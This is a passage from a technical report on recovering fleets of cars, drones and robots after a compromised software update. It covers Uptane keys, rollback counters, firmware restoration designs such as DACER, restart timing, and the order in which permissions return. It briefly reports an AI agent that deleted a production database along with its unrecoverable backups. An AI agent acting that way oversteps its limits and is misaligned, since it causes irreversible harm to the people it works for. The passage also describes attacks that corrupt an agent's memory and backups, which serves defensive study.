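The manufacturer can't safely replace stolen ECU keys over the network, because it can't tell whether it is talking to the ECU or to the attacker. A technician has to install new ones at the car. Uptane's Director may treat the unfamiliar keys as a sign of attack, so Uptane recommends a separate way for authorised mechanics to report the change, such as a phone call or a private website. It describes a temporary "unlock" that lets the car report its own new keys, but warns that a real attack could then go unnoticed, so mechanics should report every change themselves during a recovery.

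### ECUs that check only one signature

An ECU that does partial verification checks the Director's instructions against a Targets key installed at the factory. It doesn't process Root files, so it can't detect that the manufacturer has revoked that key.

The manufacturer can't safely replace a stolen key by using it to sign a message introducing a new one. The thief could sign a similar message introducing their own key, and the ECU would have no way to distinguish the two messages. Full-verification ECUs avoid this problem because they accept a key change only if it is signed with the Root keys, which the thief doesn't have.

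The stolen key therefore keeps working on a partial-verification ECU after the manufacturer has revoked it everywhere else. An attacker who can send messages on the car's internal network could use the key months later to install malware on a brake ECU. The risk ends when a technician replaces the ECU's stored Root file, perhaps by installing a new image that contains the new file.

A company ordering new cars can avoid much of this. The Uptane Standard allows a partial-verification ECU to read the Director's Root file as an extra step, which gives it a secure way to receive a new Targets key. If the threshold is five signatures, the ECU has to check five when the online keys change and up to ten when the Root keys change. These checks may be slow on a small chip, but they should be rare.

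### Why cars refuse the previous version

Uptane calls the rollback counter a release counter and stores it in the Targets file. Suppose the clean version 41 of the braking software has release counter 7 and the attacker's version 42 has release counter 8. A car that has installed version 42 refuses version 41 because 7 is lower than 8, even though the manufacturer's signature on version 41 is genuine.

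Uptane says a manufacturer could make rollback easy by never raising the counter, but advises against it because an attacker who controlled the Director could then send every car an old version with a known flaw.

To recover, engineers roll forward. They take the contents of version 41, fix the weakness the attacker used if that version has it, and issue the result as version 43. The new counter has to be signed with the Image repository's offline keys, or with the supplier's keys if the supplier signs its own images, and the Director has to list the same number. Uptane describes this as cumbersome, but the same requirement stops an intruder who controls only the Director from reissuing old software this way.

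Counter 9 is a better choice for version 43 than counter 8. ECUs accept a counter equal to the last one, so cars with version 42, which has counter 8, would install version 43 with either. But if version 43 had counter 8, a repaired car would still accept version 42 if the attacker could get it offered again. With counter 9, the car refuses version 42. Cars that never received version 42 are still at counter 7 and also accept version 43, so one package serves the whole fleet.

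The manufacturer should also delete version 42 from the Image repository's Targets list, so that full-verification ECUs refuse it whatever its counter. Uptane recommends removing obsolete images in the same way, but cautions that some cars need to install an intermediate version before the newest one. If the manufacturer has deleted that intermediate version, a car that was in storage during the attack can't update to the clean software.

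### If the attacker sets the counter to its maximum

The attacker could have given version 42 the highest counter value the ECU can store, which is 4,294,967,295 for a 32-bit counter. No later version could then have a higher value.

Under the Uptane Standard the car could still be updated, because an update's counter may equal the installed version's. The manufacturer would give version 43 and every later version the maximum counter too. But the counter could then no longer distinguish old software from new, and the car's protection against version 42 would depend on the Image repository's list. A partial-verification ECU doesn't check that list, so an attacker who still had the Director's old Targets key could reinstall version 42 on it. An ECU designed to require a strictly higher counter would accept no further updates.

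How easily an attacker could do this depends on how the ECU verifies updates. If the manufacturer follows the Standard's advice, a full-verification ECU requires both repositories to list the same counter, so the attacker would need the offline keys or would have to get the people who sign to approve an inflated counter. For a partial-verification ECU, the Director's stolen online key is enough.

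Attackers can also inflate the version numbers of the signed files themselves, so that clients treat every genuine later file as old. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017), in *Mercury*, call this a fast-forward attack. They studied public software collections such as the Python Package Index and considered the attack much less severe than a rollback, because it only blocks installation. An attacker who controls the server can already do that by sending nothing. This reasoning holds for a laptop running uncompromised software, but in a car already running the malicious version 42, blocking the next installation keeps the malware in place.

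Kuppusamy and colleagues propose first restoring the repository from an offline backup and replacing the online keys that sign Snapshot files. In The Update Framework, when a client sees in a new Root file that the Timestamp or Snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its stored Timestamp and Snapshot files. This removes any version numbers the attacker inflated, so the client accepts the genuine files. A thief with only the online keys can't trigger the deletion, because it requires signatures from a minimum number of Root keys. Recovery also uses little bandwidth. From a month of download records from the Python Package Index, they estimated that each returning user would download about 320 kilobytes of signed files after a compromise, roughly half the size of an average package.

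Replacing the keys doesn't reset an inflated release counter. The counter is in the Targets file, and the Uptane Standard has ECUs delete only the Timestamp and Snapshot files after a key change. It has them compare a new Targets file's version number with the stored one, so an inflated version number would also remain. A technician can reset both numbers by overwriting the stored files, which Uptane's manual procedures already call for. But if a chip records its counter by burning fuses, nobody can lower the number, and the chip may need replacing.

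Manufacturers could prevent the problem by having each ECU refuse any image that raises its counter by more than, say, 1,000. An attacker would then need to get more than four million packages accepted to exhaust a 32-bit counter, while a car that had missed hundreds of legitimate releases could still catch up. Uptane doesn't require such a limit.

A similar attack works on a car's clock. ECUs need the correct time to know whether a signed file has expired, and they won't accept an earlier time from the same time source. Someone who stole the time source's key could set the clock years ahead, and the car would then reject every genuine file as expired. Uptane again recovers by changing the key. When an ECU learns that the time source has a new key, it resets its clock to a minimal value and gets the time again. Uptane also advises against using civilian GPS as the secure time source, because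 attackers can imitate its signals. Drone operators in particular should check whether their aircraft do this, since they already carry GPS receivers.

### Logins and access rules on the fleet server

Signing keys protect software packages, but ordinary logins usually control access to commands and sensor data. The DJI Romo flaw of February 2026, which let one engineer control about 6,700 robot vacuums, involved no stolen signing key or malicious update. The engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his own vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of vacuums in 24 countries. Android Authority reports that his access also extended to DJI's power stations.

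DroneXL (2026) reports that the vacuums sent their messages through a central server called a broker, which sorts messages into topics that users subscribe to, and that DJI's broker didn't check which topics each user was allowed to receive. Anyone with one valid login could therefore subscribe to every topic. DJI fixed this with automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, but at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February. SlashGear lists access to video without the security PIN among the remaining concerns.

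Cancelling Azdoufal's token would have shut him out but would not have fixed the flaw, because any other owner's token would have worked as well. Changing every password and token after a break-in deals with stolen logins but not with faulty access rules. Engineers should test those rules by logging in as one car and trying to read another car's cameras or send it a command. The server should refuse both. If it doesn't, malware in one car could use that car's genuine login to reach the rest of the fleet.

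Uptane recommends that only the manufacturer be able to upload images or edit the inventory database, that each user see only certain information, and that staff use more than one form of authentication. After an intrusion, the operator should also end every open session, because an intruder who is already logged in may keep access even after passwords change. The operator should change each car's login only after clearing the car, because any malware still on it could copy the new login.

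### Sending the first clean update

New online keys should go on a rebuilt server, because an intruder who still has access to the old one could copy them within minutes. The computers that build the software should be rebuilt too. The 2016 paper that introduced Uptane excludes attacks on a company's build system from its scope. Uptane's later guidance points to in-toto, a framework in which each person or program that handles the code signs a record of its step. A checker compares these records with a signed policy and rejects software that skipped a step or was handled by an unauthorised person or program.

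Before signing version 43, the manufacturer should confirm that it has the files the supplier meant to send. Uptane suggests a video call in which a known contact at the supplier gives the files' hashes and the manufacturer compares them with its own. The manufacturer then installs the update on a few reserved vehicles before offering it to the rest.

The repaired brake software also has to work with the rest of the car. The Director normally works out safe combinations from the car's report of what it has installed, but after a compromise that report may be false. Uptane's guidance is to avoid sending a new set of images if it conflicts with any version that might still be in the car. For a suspect car, the operator should plan the update from a technician's inspection or an attestation, or replace the software on every ECU during a workshop visit.

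Changing the Image repository's Root keys requires an extra step if there is no new software to send. Cars check for that repository's new Root file only when the Director lists an image for them to install. Uptane therefore recommends sending at least one ECU a dummy update that changes only a version number. If a malicious package is still in circulation, version 43 can replace the dummy update once the company has decided who may send updates again.

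## Reinstalling software and choosing when to restart

Once the manufacturer can sign and send version 43, every affected car still has to remove version 42 from storage, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, and from working memory, where the processor runs it. Writing clean software to storage doesn't interrupt the running program, so an ECU can often do it immediately, even on the road. The ECU must restart to clear working memory and load the clean version, and a brake ECU can't control the brakes while it restarts.

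An ECU typically takes 50 to 100 milliseconds to start, and a car at 100 km/h travels less than 3 metres in that time. But if the brake ECU fails to start again, an empty robotaxi has nobody to press the brake pedal. The computer that runs the AI driver takes longer to start. Reading a 5-gigabyte model from storage at 1 gigabyte per second takes 5 seconds, during which the car travels about 140 metres.

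An ECU needs its old software restored before it restarts, or it will load version 42 again. But version 42 keeps running until the restart and can write itself back to storage in the meantime. In *Enabling Real-Time Restoration of Compromised ECU Firmware in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Dafoe, Singh and colleagues prevent this by having the ECU's flash controller restore the old software and then block all writes until the ECU has restarted. Another computer in the car detects the infected ECU from its network traffic and sends the order to restore. Because the order has to pass through the infected software, it is hidden inside ordinary-looking messages. On their test bench, sending the order and restoring the software took about 8.5 seconds. They assume that the malware doesn't block all messages, arguing that this would stop the ECU from working, which would be an obvious sign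 of compromise.

While the freeze lasts, the ECU can't save logs or store version 43 either. Restoring early is still worthwhile when the restart has to wait, because any unplanned restart, such as one after a voltage dip, will then load clean software.

### Two banks of storage

Restoring software quickly requires a clean copy already in the machine. Many devices keep one by using two storage banks. For example, an electronic control unit (ECU) runs version 41 from bank A while it writes the next version to bank B. When the new version is complete, the ECU changes the setting that selects the startup bank, then restarts. If the new version doesn't work, the ECU changes the setting back. Two banks need twice the storage, so a 20-megabyte brake program needs 40 megabytes.

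The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a cheaper alternative, a file system that keeps a history of versions. The car downloads only the changed files, in the background, and runs the new version after a restart. The file system needs no second bank and can return to any of several earlier versions.

Both arrangements work well after a faulty update, but a compromised update may have destroyed the old copy. Software running from bank B usually has permission to write to bank A so that it can install the next update there. Version 42 could erase version 41 as soon as it started, or delete the history in a versioned file system.

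Even when version 41 survives and the release counter doesn't block it, it is only a stopgap until version 43 arrives.

### Backups out of the malware's reach

Some of the clearest evidence on where to keep the clean copy comes from experiments on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. These agents can change the files that hold their memory, instructions and settings, so an attacker who controls an agent can use its permissions to corrupt those files. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested whether backups could undo the damage.

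In each test, the researchers backed up the agent's files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and tried to restore them. They kept the backup either under the agent's own account or under a separate account that the agent couldn't write to. Both backups worked when the attacker corrupted only the working files. When the attacker also tried to destroy the backup, the one under the agent's account was lost, but the one under the separate account restored every byte. The backup under the separate account also worked in all eight further attacks.

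When the researchers made the agent's memory file read-only and gave ownership to the administrator, the agent could no longer edit the file but could still delete or replace it. Three stronger controls blocked all six tampering methods they tried, but also blocked the agent's legitimate changes. That is a serious drawback for an agent's memory, but it matters much less for a backup of brake software, which needs to change only when the manufacturer releases a new version.

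These tests ran on Linux computers, and Chen and colleagues assumed the operating system remained trustworthy. A compromised update may replace an ECU's operating system, in which case a separate user account gives no protection. In a vehicle, the barrier has to be in hardware, such as a flash controller with its own firmware or a memory chip that the ECU can read but not write.

The experiments also leave open which backup to restore. A recent one may already contain the attacker's changes, while an older one discards more legitimate work. Every successful restore in the main tests lost the one legitimate change made after the backup. In 236 ordinary sessions, agents changed an average of 0.15 to 2.09 files, depending on the kind of work. Machines probably differ in the same way. A brake ECU changes little between updates, while a warehouse robot may revise its map every day. Restoring old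 data can also be dangerous. If a technician replaced a car's lidar after the backup, the old calibration would make the car misjudge distances.

### How DACER repairs a car's computers

An ECU that restores its own storage can't decide when to restart, because it has no information about what the rest of the car is doing. In DACER, a design that Dafoe and colleagues published in August 2026, each ECU repairs its own storage, and the car's main controller, which makes the high-level driving decisions, decides when the ECU restarts. Between the main controller and the ECUs are zone controllers, which are more powerful than the ECUs and each manage a group of them.

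Like FSAVER, DACER relies on a protected area in each computer's processor. All the protected areas in a group share a secret key and a counter. A repair goes through these steps:

1. The protected area of each ECU runs FSAVER's spot checks, and if one fails, the flash controller restores the previous version immediately.
2. At regular intervals, every protected area in the group uses the shared key and counter to work out which computer must answer a challenge, which ones will verify the answer, and a secret value that serves as the answer. They all get the same result without exchanging messages.
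3. The challenged ECU's protected area releases the secret value only if the ECU has passed every software check since its last restart. The ordinary software then broadcasts the value to the group.
4. Each verifier compares the broadcast with its own copy of the value. If the value is wrong or doesn't arrive, and the verifier has passed its own software checks, it sends an alarm with a code that only holders of the group's key can compute.
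5. The zone controller checks the alarm, adds a code of its own and forwards it to the main controller.
6. The main controller chooses a safe moment and orders the restart. The order reaches the ECU through a wire to its reset pin, which only the protected area of the controller above it can use.

Malware in the ECU can't fake a healthy answer, because it never receives the secret value after a failed check. Blocking the broadcast doesn't help it, since the verifiers treat a missing broadcast as a failure. Malware in a verifier that hasn't yet failed its own checks can raise a false alarm against a healthy ECU, but this causes only one unnecessary restart, at a time the main controller classifies as safe.

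The shared key is a weakness because someone who extracted it from one chip could compute the correct answer for every other computer in the group. Dafoe and colleagues assume that the protected areas are secure and treat attacks on them as out of scope.

### What the test bench and the analysis show

The DACER bench used six Raspberry Pi computers as stand-ins for ECUs, connected by the kind of network used in cars, and a separate development board as flash storage. As in FSAVER, the controller restores only its record of where the old version is stored, but in DACER this record covers the whole storage device. Restoring the old software took 1,315.5 milliseconds, although the board's old USB connection slowed it down. Computing a challenge took 14.5 milliseconds, producing the answer took 7.7 and verifying it took 7.8.

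These figures show that small computers can run the checks continuously. Nobody drove a vehicle with the system in it, and the bench tests didn't cover whether a main controller could pick a safe moment to restart a brake ECU.

The paper also calculates the mean time to repair, defined as the time from infection until the main controller can order the restart. For an ECU in a group of 20, it is 41.16 seconds. Each ECU checks itself every 4 seconds, with a 98.2% chance of detecting the malware. Infection happens on average halfway between two checks, so the mean time to detection is 4/0.982 − 2, or about 2.1 seconds. The group then challenges one of its 20 members at random every 2 seconds, so reaching the infected one takes an average of 20 × 2 − 1, or 39 seconds. The small remainder comes from rounds that fail because the verifiers or the controllers above them are infected too.

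Zone controllers form a smaller group and take about 9 seconds. The main controller takes about 2 seconds because it relies only on its own checks. A manufacturer could cut the mean wait for ECUs from 41 seconds to 6 by challenging eight of them at a time.

For a compromised update, 41 seconds is too optimistic. That figure excludes the restart, and a car on a motorway may need several more minutes to reach an exit. The calculation also assumes that malware makes up enough of the software for each check to catch it 98.2% of the time. If the attacker changed so little that each check had only a 10% chance of catching it, detection alone would take 38 seconds and the total would be about 77 seconds. The calculation also treats infections as independent events that affect each computer about every 90 minutes, but one malicious update could infect every ECU in the group on the same night and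 leave no healthy verifier.

DACER's most serious limitation, which FSAVER shares, is that it treats software with a valid signature as clean, so the flash controller would never replace version 42. DACER's rollback and reset wires would still be useful if the operator could trigger them from outside the ECU. The design that hides its restore order in ordinary-looking messages allows outside triggering, because another computer in the car sends the order. A manufacturer could combine the two designs and let the car accept a restore order signed with offline keys.

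### Repairing the main controller first

If every computer in the car is infected, DACER repairs them from the top down. The main controller comes first because it decides when the others restart. It then detects and restarts the infected zone controllers. The ECUs come last because clean zone controllers can verify them and forward alarms instead of suppressing them.

The main controller has nothing above it to order its restart, so Dafoe and colleagues give its protected area a direct physical link to the vehicle's operator, such as a warning light that the ordinary software can't switch off. The operator parks the car and restarts the main controller by hand.

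This works for a car with a driver. In a robotaxi, the main controller may be running the compromised AI driver, and nobody is on board to see the light or park. A separate safety controller, which DACER doesn't include, would have to stop the car. Someone would then have to go to the car, unless the safety controller could also restart the main controller.

The proof that every infected computer eventually gets repaired also assumes that a repaired computer stays clean long enough to help repair the ones below it. This may not hold in a car where other ECUs are still infected, because one of them could put a repaired ECU on the same network into reprogramming mode and infect it again. Researchers have found ECUs that enter this mode without proper authentication.

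A parked car allows a simpler method. A technician can restore the storage of every computer, keep all of it frozen, and then cut the power to the whole car, so that no infected program is running when the power returns. The technician has to confirm that every computer's storage is clean before cutting the power, because one missed computer could reinfect the rest. Investigators also need to copy the working memory before then.

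### When to restart

Dafoe and colleagues describe the restart policy as an open challenge. They suggest that a driverless car could schedule the restart itself or drive to a safe state first, and that a car with a driver could ask the driver to pull over. They expect that less critical ECUs could restart on the road with little risk.

That expectation needs testing for each model of car. The Jeep fault of October 2025 could cut power to the wheels, even though it began in a communications box, which few people would call critical. Restarting such a box on a motorway might do the same.

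A cautious policy would depend on what the machine loses during the restart:

| Computer | What stops | When to restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Car's music and navigation unit | Screen and sound | Any time, if tests show that nothing else depends on it |
| Brake or steering ECU | Control of that function | Parked, with the wheels blocked |
| Computer running the AI driver | Perception and planning | Parked, or while a separate safety controller drives |
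| Drone's flight controller | Balance | Landed |
| Warehouse robot's drive controller | Movement | Standing clear of exits with its load set down |

The wheels need blocks because the parking brake may depend on an ECU that is about to restart. A car moving in a motorway lane has a safe restart window of under half a second, which is too short to rely on.

Waiting is also risky, because version 42 keeps running until the restart and may send harmful commands. If a brake ECU is already misbehaving on the road, a brief loss of braking on a clear, straight stretch could be safer than ten more minutes under the attacker's control. A main controller would need a rule for this choice in advance, and no published design provides one.

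### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, which don't include the United States. It covers cars, vans, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles, but not drones or warehouse robots. Under UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the official Spanish text, a manufacturer must ensure that a vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state after an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. Zastrow (2021), a presentation that summarises the regulation in English, lists only the first option. The safe-state option matters after an attack because the previous version may not be safe to run.

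The vehicle may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it and, if necessary, to return to the previous version or to a safe state. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent driving until the update is complete. The manufacturer must also show how it will tell the user whether the update succeeded. The definition of a user includes a fleet operator's employees, so a robotaxi company can receive these messages for its empty cars.

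These rules protect against a power failure or lost connection during an installation. The fallback rule doesn't require a car to reverse a compromised update that installs successfully, because the installation hasn't failed. The text also defines execution as installing and activating an update that the vehicle has downloaded, so it is unclear whether the ban on driving would apply when a flash controller restores a copy already in the car. A manufacturer that wants to restore software on the road should settle this with the approval authority in advance.

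### Workshop or remote repair

The most important disagreement is over whether to repair compromised cars remotely. Uptane advises manufacturers to bring affected vehicles in, inspect them, and replace the images and signed files on all ECUs. Its main reason is that remote updates are hard to confirm without trusted hardware, since malware could discard an update and report that it was installed.

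DACER and similar designs supply the missing hardware described in Uptane's warning. The flash controller can restore the old version without help from the infected software, and the reset wire forces a restart that the software can't block. So the two sides could agree about a car with this hardware, though they would still differ over how far to trust it, since a flaw in the protected area or in the flash controller's firmware would defeat the repair. Existing cars may have suitable processors, but they also need the reset wires, which a software update can't add.

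Uptane gives another reason for inspection, which would remain even with better chips. Malicious commands may have overheated a battery or worn down the brakes, and restoring the software doesn't repair that damage. Some updates also need skilled work afterwards. Regulation 156 gives the example of recalibrating a sensor, and allows such an update only when a competent person is present or in control of it.

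The attack on the satellite company Viasat shows what happens when an intruder disables the devices that remote repair depends on, although it targeted broadband modems rather than robots or vehicles and used commands rather than a software update. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that managed the modems. They sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in their flash memory, and tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network.

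Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022), an independent researcher's analysis, compared the flash memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one and confirmed that a destructive pattern had been written over the data. Viasat found no evidence of tampering with its firmware or update process. According to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, Britain, the United States and the EU officially blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such operations.

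Viasat repaired some modems over the air and replaced those it couldn't fix that way. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors. A factory reset could have revived the old ones, but the company considered replacement the quickest way to restore service. A fleet operator could similarly keep spare ECUs loaded with clean software, so that a technician can swap the part instead of reinstalling its software. Each spare would still need its own new keys.

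The modems also connected wind turbines to their operators. The German manufacturer Enercon reported that about 5,800 of its turbines lost remote monitoring and control. They kept generating electricity because each turbine's own controller can run it without the satellite link. In contrast, Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in the road when they lost their cloud platform in 2026. A turbine is easier to leave alone than a car in traffic, but both cases suggest that a machine should be able to stay safe for days without its fleet server, since repairs may take that long.

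Repairing a robotaxi fleet by hand would take over a week even in good conditions. If 3,900 vehicles, slightly more than Waymo recalled in May 2026, each need 2 hours in a workshop with 40 bays, the work comes to 7,800 hours, or 195 hours per bay. That is about 8 days if the workshop never closes, or nearly 20 days with one ten-hour shift a day. This estimate leaves out the time to tow in cars whose AI drivers can't be trusted, and any car that needs new parts will take longer.

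Remote repair could shorten the queue. If four-fifths of the cars had hardware that could restore them where they were parked and prove the result, the remaining 780 would need only 39 hours in the same bays. The operator should first send to the workshop any car that behaved strangely before it stopped, and any car whose brake or steering ECUs can't prove what they are running. The other cars would still need a physical inspection, but a technician could do it at the depot without using a bay.

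Workshops can also spread the infection. Dafoe and colleagues list diagnostic tools as one way malware enters ECUs, and a technician's infected laptop could infect every car the workshop repairs. The workshop should load its tools from the offline backup, keep them off the company network, and use separate equipment to read back the storage of the first few repaired cars before repairing the rest.

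## The order in which read, write and privileged access return

Once a car has clean software and new keys, the operator has to decide who may watch it, move it and change what it runs, and in which order to restore those permissions. Security teams that rebuild an office network usually let people observe first, then make changes, then administer. Recent work on AI agents recommends a similar order. Robots and vehicles need several exceptions to it, because keeping a machine safe requires write access, and the operator may need to take a privileged action before trusting its reports.

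### Observe, change, administer

Office teams restore read-only access first because someone who can only read can't delete files or install malware. A few days of logs of read-only use may also show whether the intruder is still active, which helps the team decide whether write access is safe. Privileged access comes last because its holder can undo the rest of the recovery, for example by creating new accounts, switching off the logging and reinstalling the malware.

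Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives similar advice for agents that write and deploy software. An agent's ordinary login should be read-only. To change something, the agent should get short-lived permission for one named action on one target. Jarmak cites a developer's report from spring 2026 that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. Nobody could recover the backups, because the same login gave access to both the database and the backup store.

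Jarmak treats reading and writing as separate design problems. One organisation reported that agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Its agents needed to see more without being able to change more. An agent investigating a failed release could read all the logs and settings, and a separate login could then allow only the one repair a person had approved. In a fleet, a remote worker could view every camera on a car but send it only a stop order. The evidence for this design is individual accounts, and Jarmak found no controlled comparison. Read access still carries risk, since an agent can leak whatever it reads, and a robotaxi's cameras record its passengers.

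Permissions also widen separately for each kind of action. Jarmak argues that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change credentials. Similarly, a month of faultless braking would not show whether a car should accept remote updates again. Jarmak would always require human approval for some irreversible or far-reaching actions, however good the record. Sending software to every machine in a fleet at once belongs in that group.

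*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recommends cutting off compromised agents' credentials and network access, then using protected, known-good sources to rebuild everything the agents can modify. It advises restoring network and messaging permissions in increments, after issuing new credentials, checking the access rules and running canary tests, which are small trials before wider use.

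*AIR* (2026) builds incident response into the agent. After each step, software checks whether the agent's action caused an incident. If it did, the agent stops the harm, restores its surroundings to a safe configuration and helps write a rule that blocks similar plans. This suits an agent that has made a mistake, but after a compromised update, the agent doing the repair might be running the attacker's code.

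Researchers have tested little of this. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and counts 452 safeguards, of which 247 aim to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Only 14 repair compromised data or software, and only 2 concern recovery after the incident, a category that includes revoking access and notifying others. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) examines ten benchmarks for agent security and finds that none measured recovery after a compromise or tested the withdrawal of a permission. The office sequence therefore rests mostly on experience and argument, and fleet operators can depart from it when they have strong physical reasons.

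### Braking and holding come first

A flying drone, a loaded gripper or a moving car can't safely go a day without write access, so something trustworthy has to have that access from the start of recovery. Making every account in an office read-only for a day would mainly result in lost work.

The safety controller should be the first component to regain write access, if the update could not have altered it. It can command only a few actions, such as braking, holding, setting down and landing, so an attacker who misused it could do much less harm than one who could steer. If the machine has no such controller, a person beside it may have to take over, which is possible with a car or a robot arm but not with a drone at 50 metres.

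### Clean software before the machine's own reports

The office team restores read access first because it can usually find some logs it trusts. But the operator of a compromised robotaxi can't trust the vehicle's own reports, so read access is of little use at first.

Operators can begin observing a car at once through sources outside the suspect software, such as street cameras, storage chips that a technician reads with separate equipment, and attestation signed by protected hardware. The car's own reports become useful only after someone has installed clean software and restarted the car. Installation is a privileged action, so privileged access has to return before these reports can be used, which reverses the order for office systems.

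The same permission can also return at very different times to different holders, so a single sequence that ends with privileged access can't describe the whole recovery. Early in the recovery, a technician with a cable and files checked offline needs permission to install software. The fleet server should get that permission back last, because a mistake there could reach every car.

### When reading opens a network path

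Collecting logs over a network may require the operator to open a connection that also carries commands. *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, from the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes one such connection. Through one network port, an operator can check the arm's status, software version and running program, and generate diagnostic reports. The same port accepts commands to load and start programs, power the arm, release its brakes and restart its safety system.

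Some of these commands, such as "play" and "brake release", work only after someone has switched the arm to remote-control mode. However, the company's list shows no such restriction on shutting down the robot and controller or on changing the operating mode. Using the mode command also disables the user's password and stops people changing the mode from the arm's own screen. An engineer who opens the port only to check the arm's status therefore also lets anyone else who can reach it shut down the arm or change its mode.

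In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed that an attacker who could reach this port could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw affected software versions before 5.25.1. The company advised customers to update, or otherwise to disable the port if they didn't need it and limit access to trusted computers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of attacks using the flaw.

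A known-good backup image from early 2026 may be free of the attacker's code and still contain this flaw. A warehouse owner who restores one should update the arm locally, from a checked file, before connecting it to any network. Until then, someone can read the logs on the arm's own screen. If a fleet needs remote logs early, the machines should send them through a channel that can't carry commands back.

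### Remote stopping long before remote driving

Remote stopping and remote driving are both forms of write access, but they need different evidence before they can be restored. A remote stop needs a way for the machine to verify the order and a trustworthy program to carry it out. Remote driving also needs cameras that show the real road, steering that responds correctly to commands, a fast connection and proof of who is at the controls. Remote stopping should return as soon as its two requirements are met, while remote driving may have to wait for days.

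The stop order also needs a definition that fits each type of machine. For a car on a motorway it should mean "leave the road and park", and for a drone "land".

The possible harm from remote driving depends on speed and on how quickly someone can withdraw the permission. Suppose a car is moving at speed v, the operator needs t seconds to notice misuse and cut off the remote driver, and the safety controller then brakes at a. If the controller also prevents the car from exceeding v, the car travels

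d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops. With t = 2 seconds and a = 5 metres per second squared, d is about 3 metres at 5 km/h and 47 metres at 50 km/h. Permission to drive at walking pace and permission to drive at city speed are therefore different permissions, and the slower one can return much earlier. The limit has to be enforced by the safety controller, since a limit inside the remote driver's own software would vanish with the first successful break-in.

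Some equipment makes it hard to return remote stop without also returning remote start. On the Universal Robots port, "stop" is available only in remote-control mode, which also enables "play" and "brake release". An owner who wants only the stop should use a separate wired circuit, such as the one behind an emergency stop button.

### How factories restart their robots

Industrial guidance orders a restart mainly by the energy each step adds. After a safety fault, a Universal Robots arm stops and powers itself off. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* gives the steps that follow:

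1. Close the warning message.
2. Restart the safety system and wait for it to return to normal.
3. Power on the arm, which then boots and sits idle.
4. Release the brakes.
5. Start the program, which runs from the beginning.

The sequence starts with restarting the safety system, which is arguably a privileged action because it affects the limits on everything else. The company recommends checking the error log before the restart, either on the screen or over a network connection. After a compromise, the screen is the better choice for the reasons above, although a compromised controller could falsify what it shows there too.

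A milder "protective stop", which the controller triggers when the arm nears a limit, leaves the power on and lets the program resume where it stopped. This saves time after a bump but would be a poor choice after an attack, because the arm would resume a movement that the attacker may have planned.

Separate steps give a person several chances to notice a problem, but some software combines the steps. ROS's *Robot state helper* describes a tool that can start the arm and release the brakes automatically in robots that run ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot programs. The owner should disable this tool during recovery, since one compromised program could otherwise carry out the whole restart.

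*Principles of operational technology cyber security*, broader guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, puts safety first for plants and other physical systems. Some systems therefore need to be "black-start compliant", meaning that security measures must not prevent a restart after a complete loss of electricity. These systems should recover with little help from others. According to NetSec.news' *Global Cybersecurity Agencies Release Principles for Securing Operational Technology*, the agencies also want an organisation whose safety systems were attacked to have a plan for sending staff to the site safely and checking the systems before work resumes.

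A robotaxi company could easily fail the black-start test. Suppose its new server gives a car a login only after the car passes attestation, but the car can send its attestation only after logging in. Neither step can happen first, so no car can return. The company needs to find such loops before an attack and keep a way around them, such as having a technician attest the car by cable.

### From a ladder to a dependency graph

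A dependency graph can represent these exceptions. Each permission is a point, and an arrow runs from one permission to another if the first must be restored before the second. Operators can restore permissions in any order that follows the arrows, and they can restore permissions that don't depend on each other at the same time. If the arrows form a loop, the fleet can't restart, because each permission in the loop depends on another that hasn't been restored.

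For each permission, the operator would record four things:

- who or what holds it
- what has to be true first
- the worst harm its holder could cause, given the machine's present position, speed and surroundings
- how quickly someone else could withdraw it

An estimate of the worst harm a permission could allow has to include harm done indirectly. Jarmak recommends tracing every login, network route and service that an agent could use, because an agent that can't delete a backup may be able to take on the role of an administrator who can. If a fleet's AI driver takes speed limits from the map, anyone who can edit the map can make cars speed, even without permission to steer.

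The record changes from minute to minute with the machine's physical state. Permission to release an arm's brakes is dangerous while the arm holds a load and much less so when the load is on the floor. When the machine's state changes, the operator should review the permissions already returned as well as the next one, and may have to take some back.

Withdrawing access must work even when messages arrive late. If a remote worker's connection freezes and the company hands control of the car to a technician at the kerb, the worker's last steering command could arrive ten seconds later. Jarmak describes a remedy from distributed computing, in which each transfer of control raises a counter and the receiving system rejects any command with an older number, even if the sender hasn't yet been told of the transfer. In a car, the safety controller would have to keep the counter. It must also take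 over steering when the permission ends, because leaving a moving car with nothing steering it would be worse than leaving the old permission in place.

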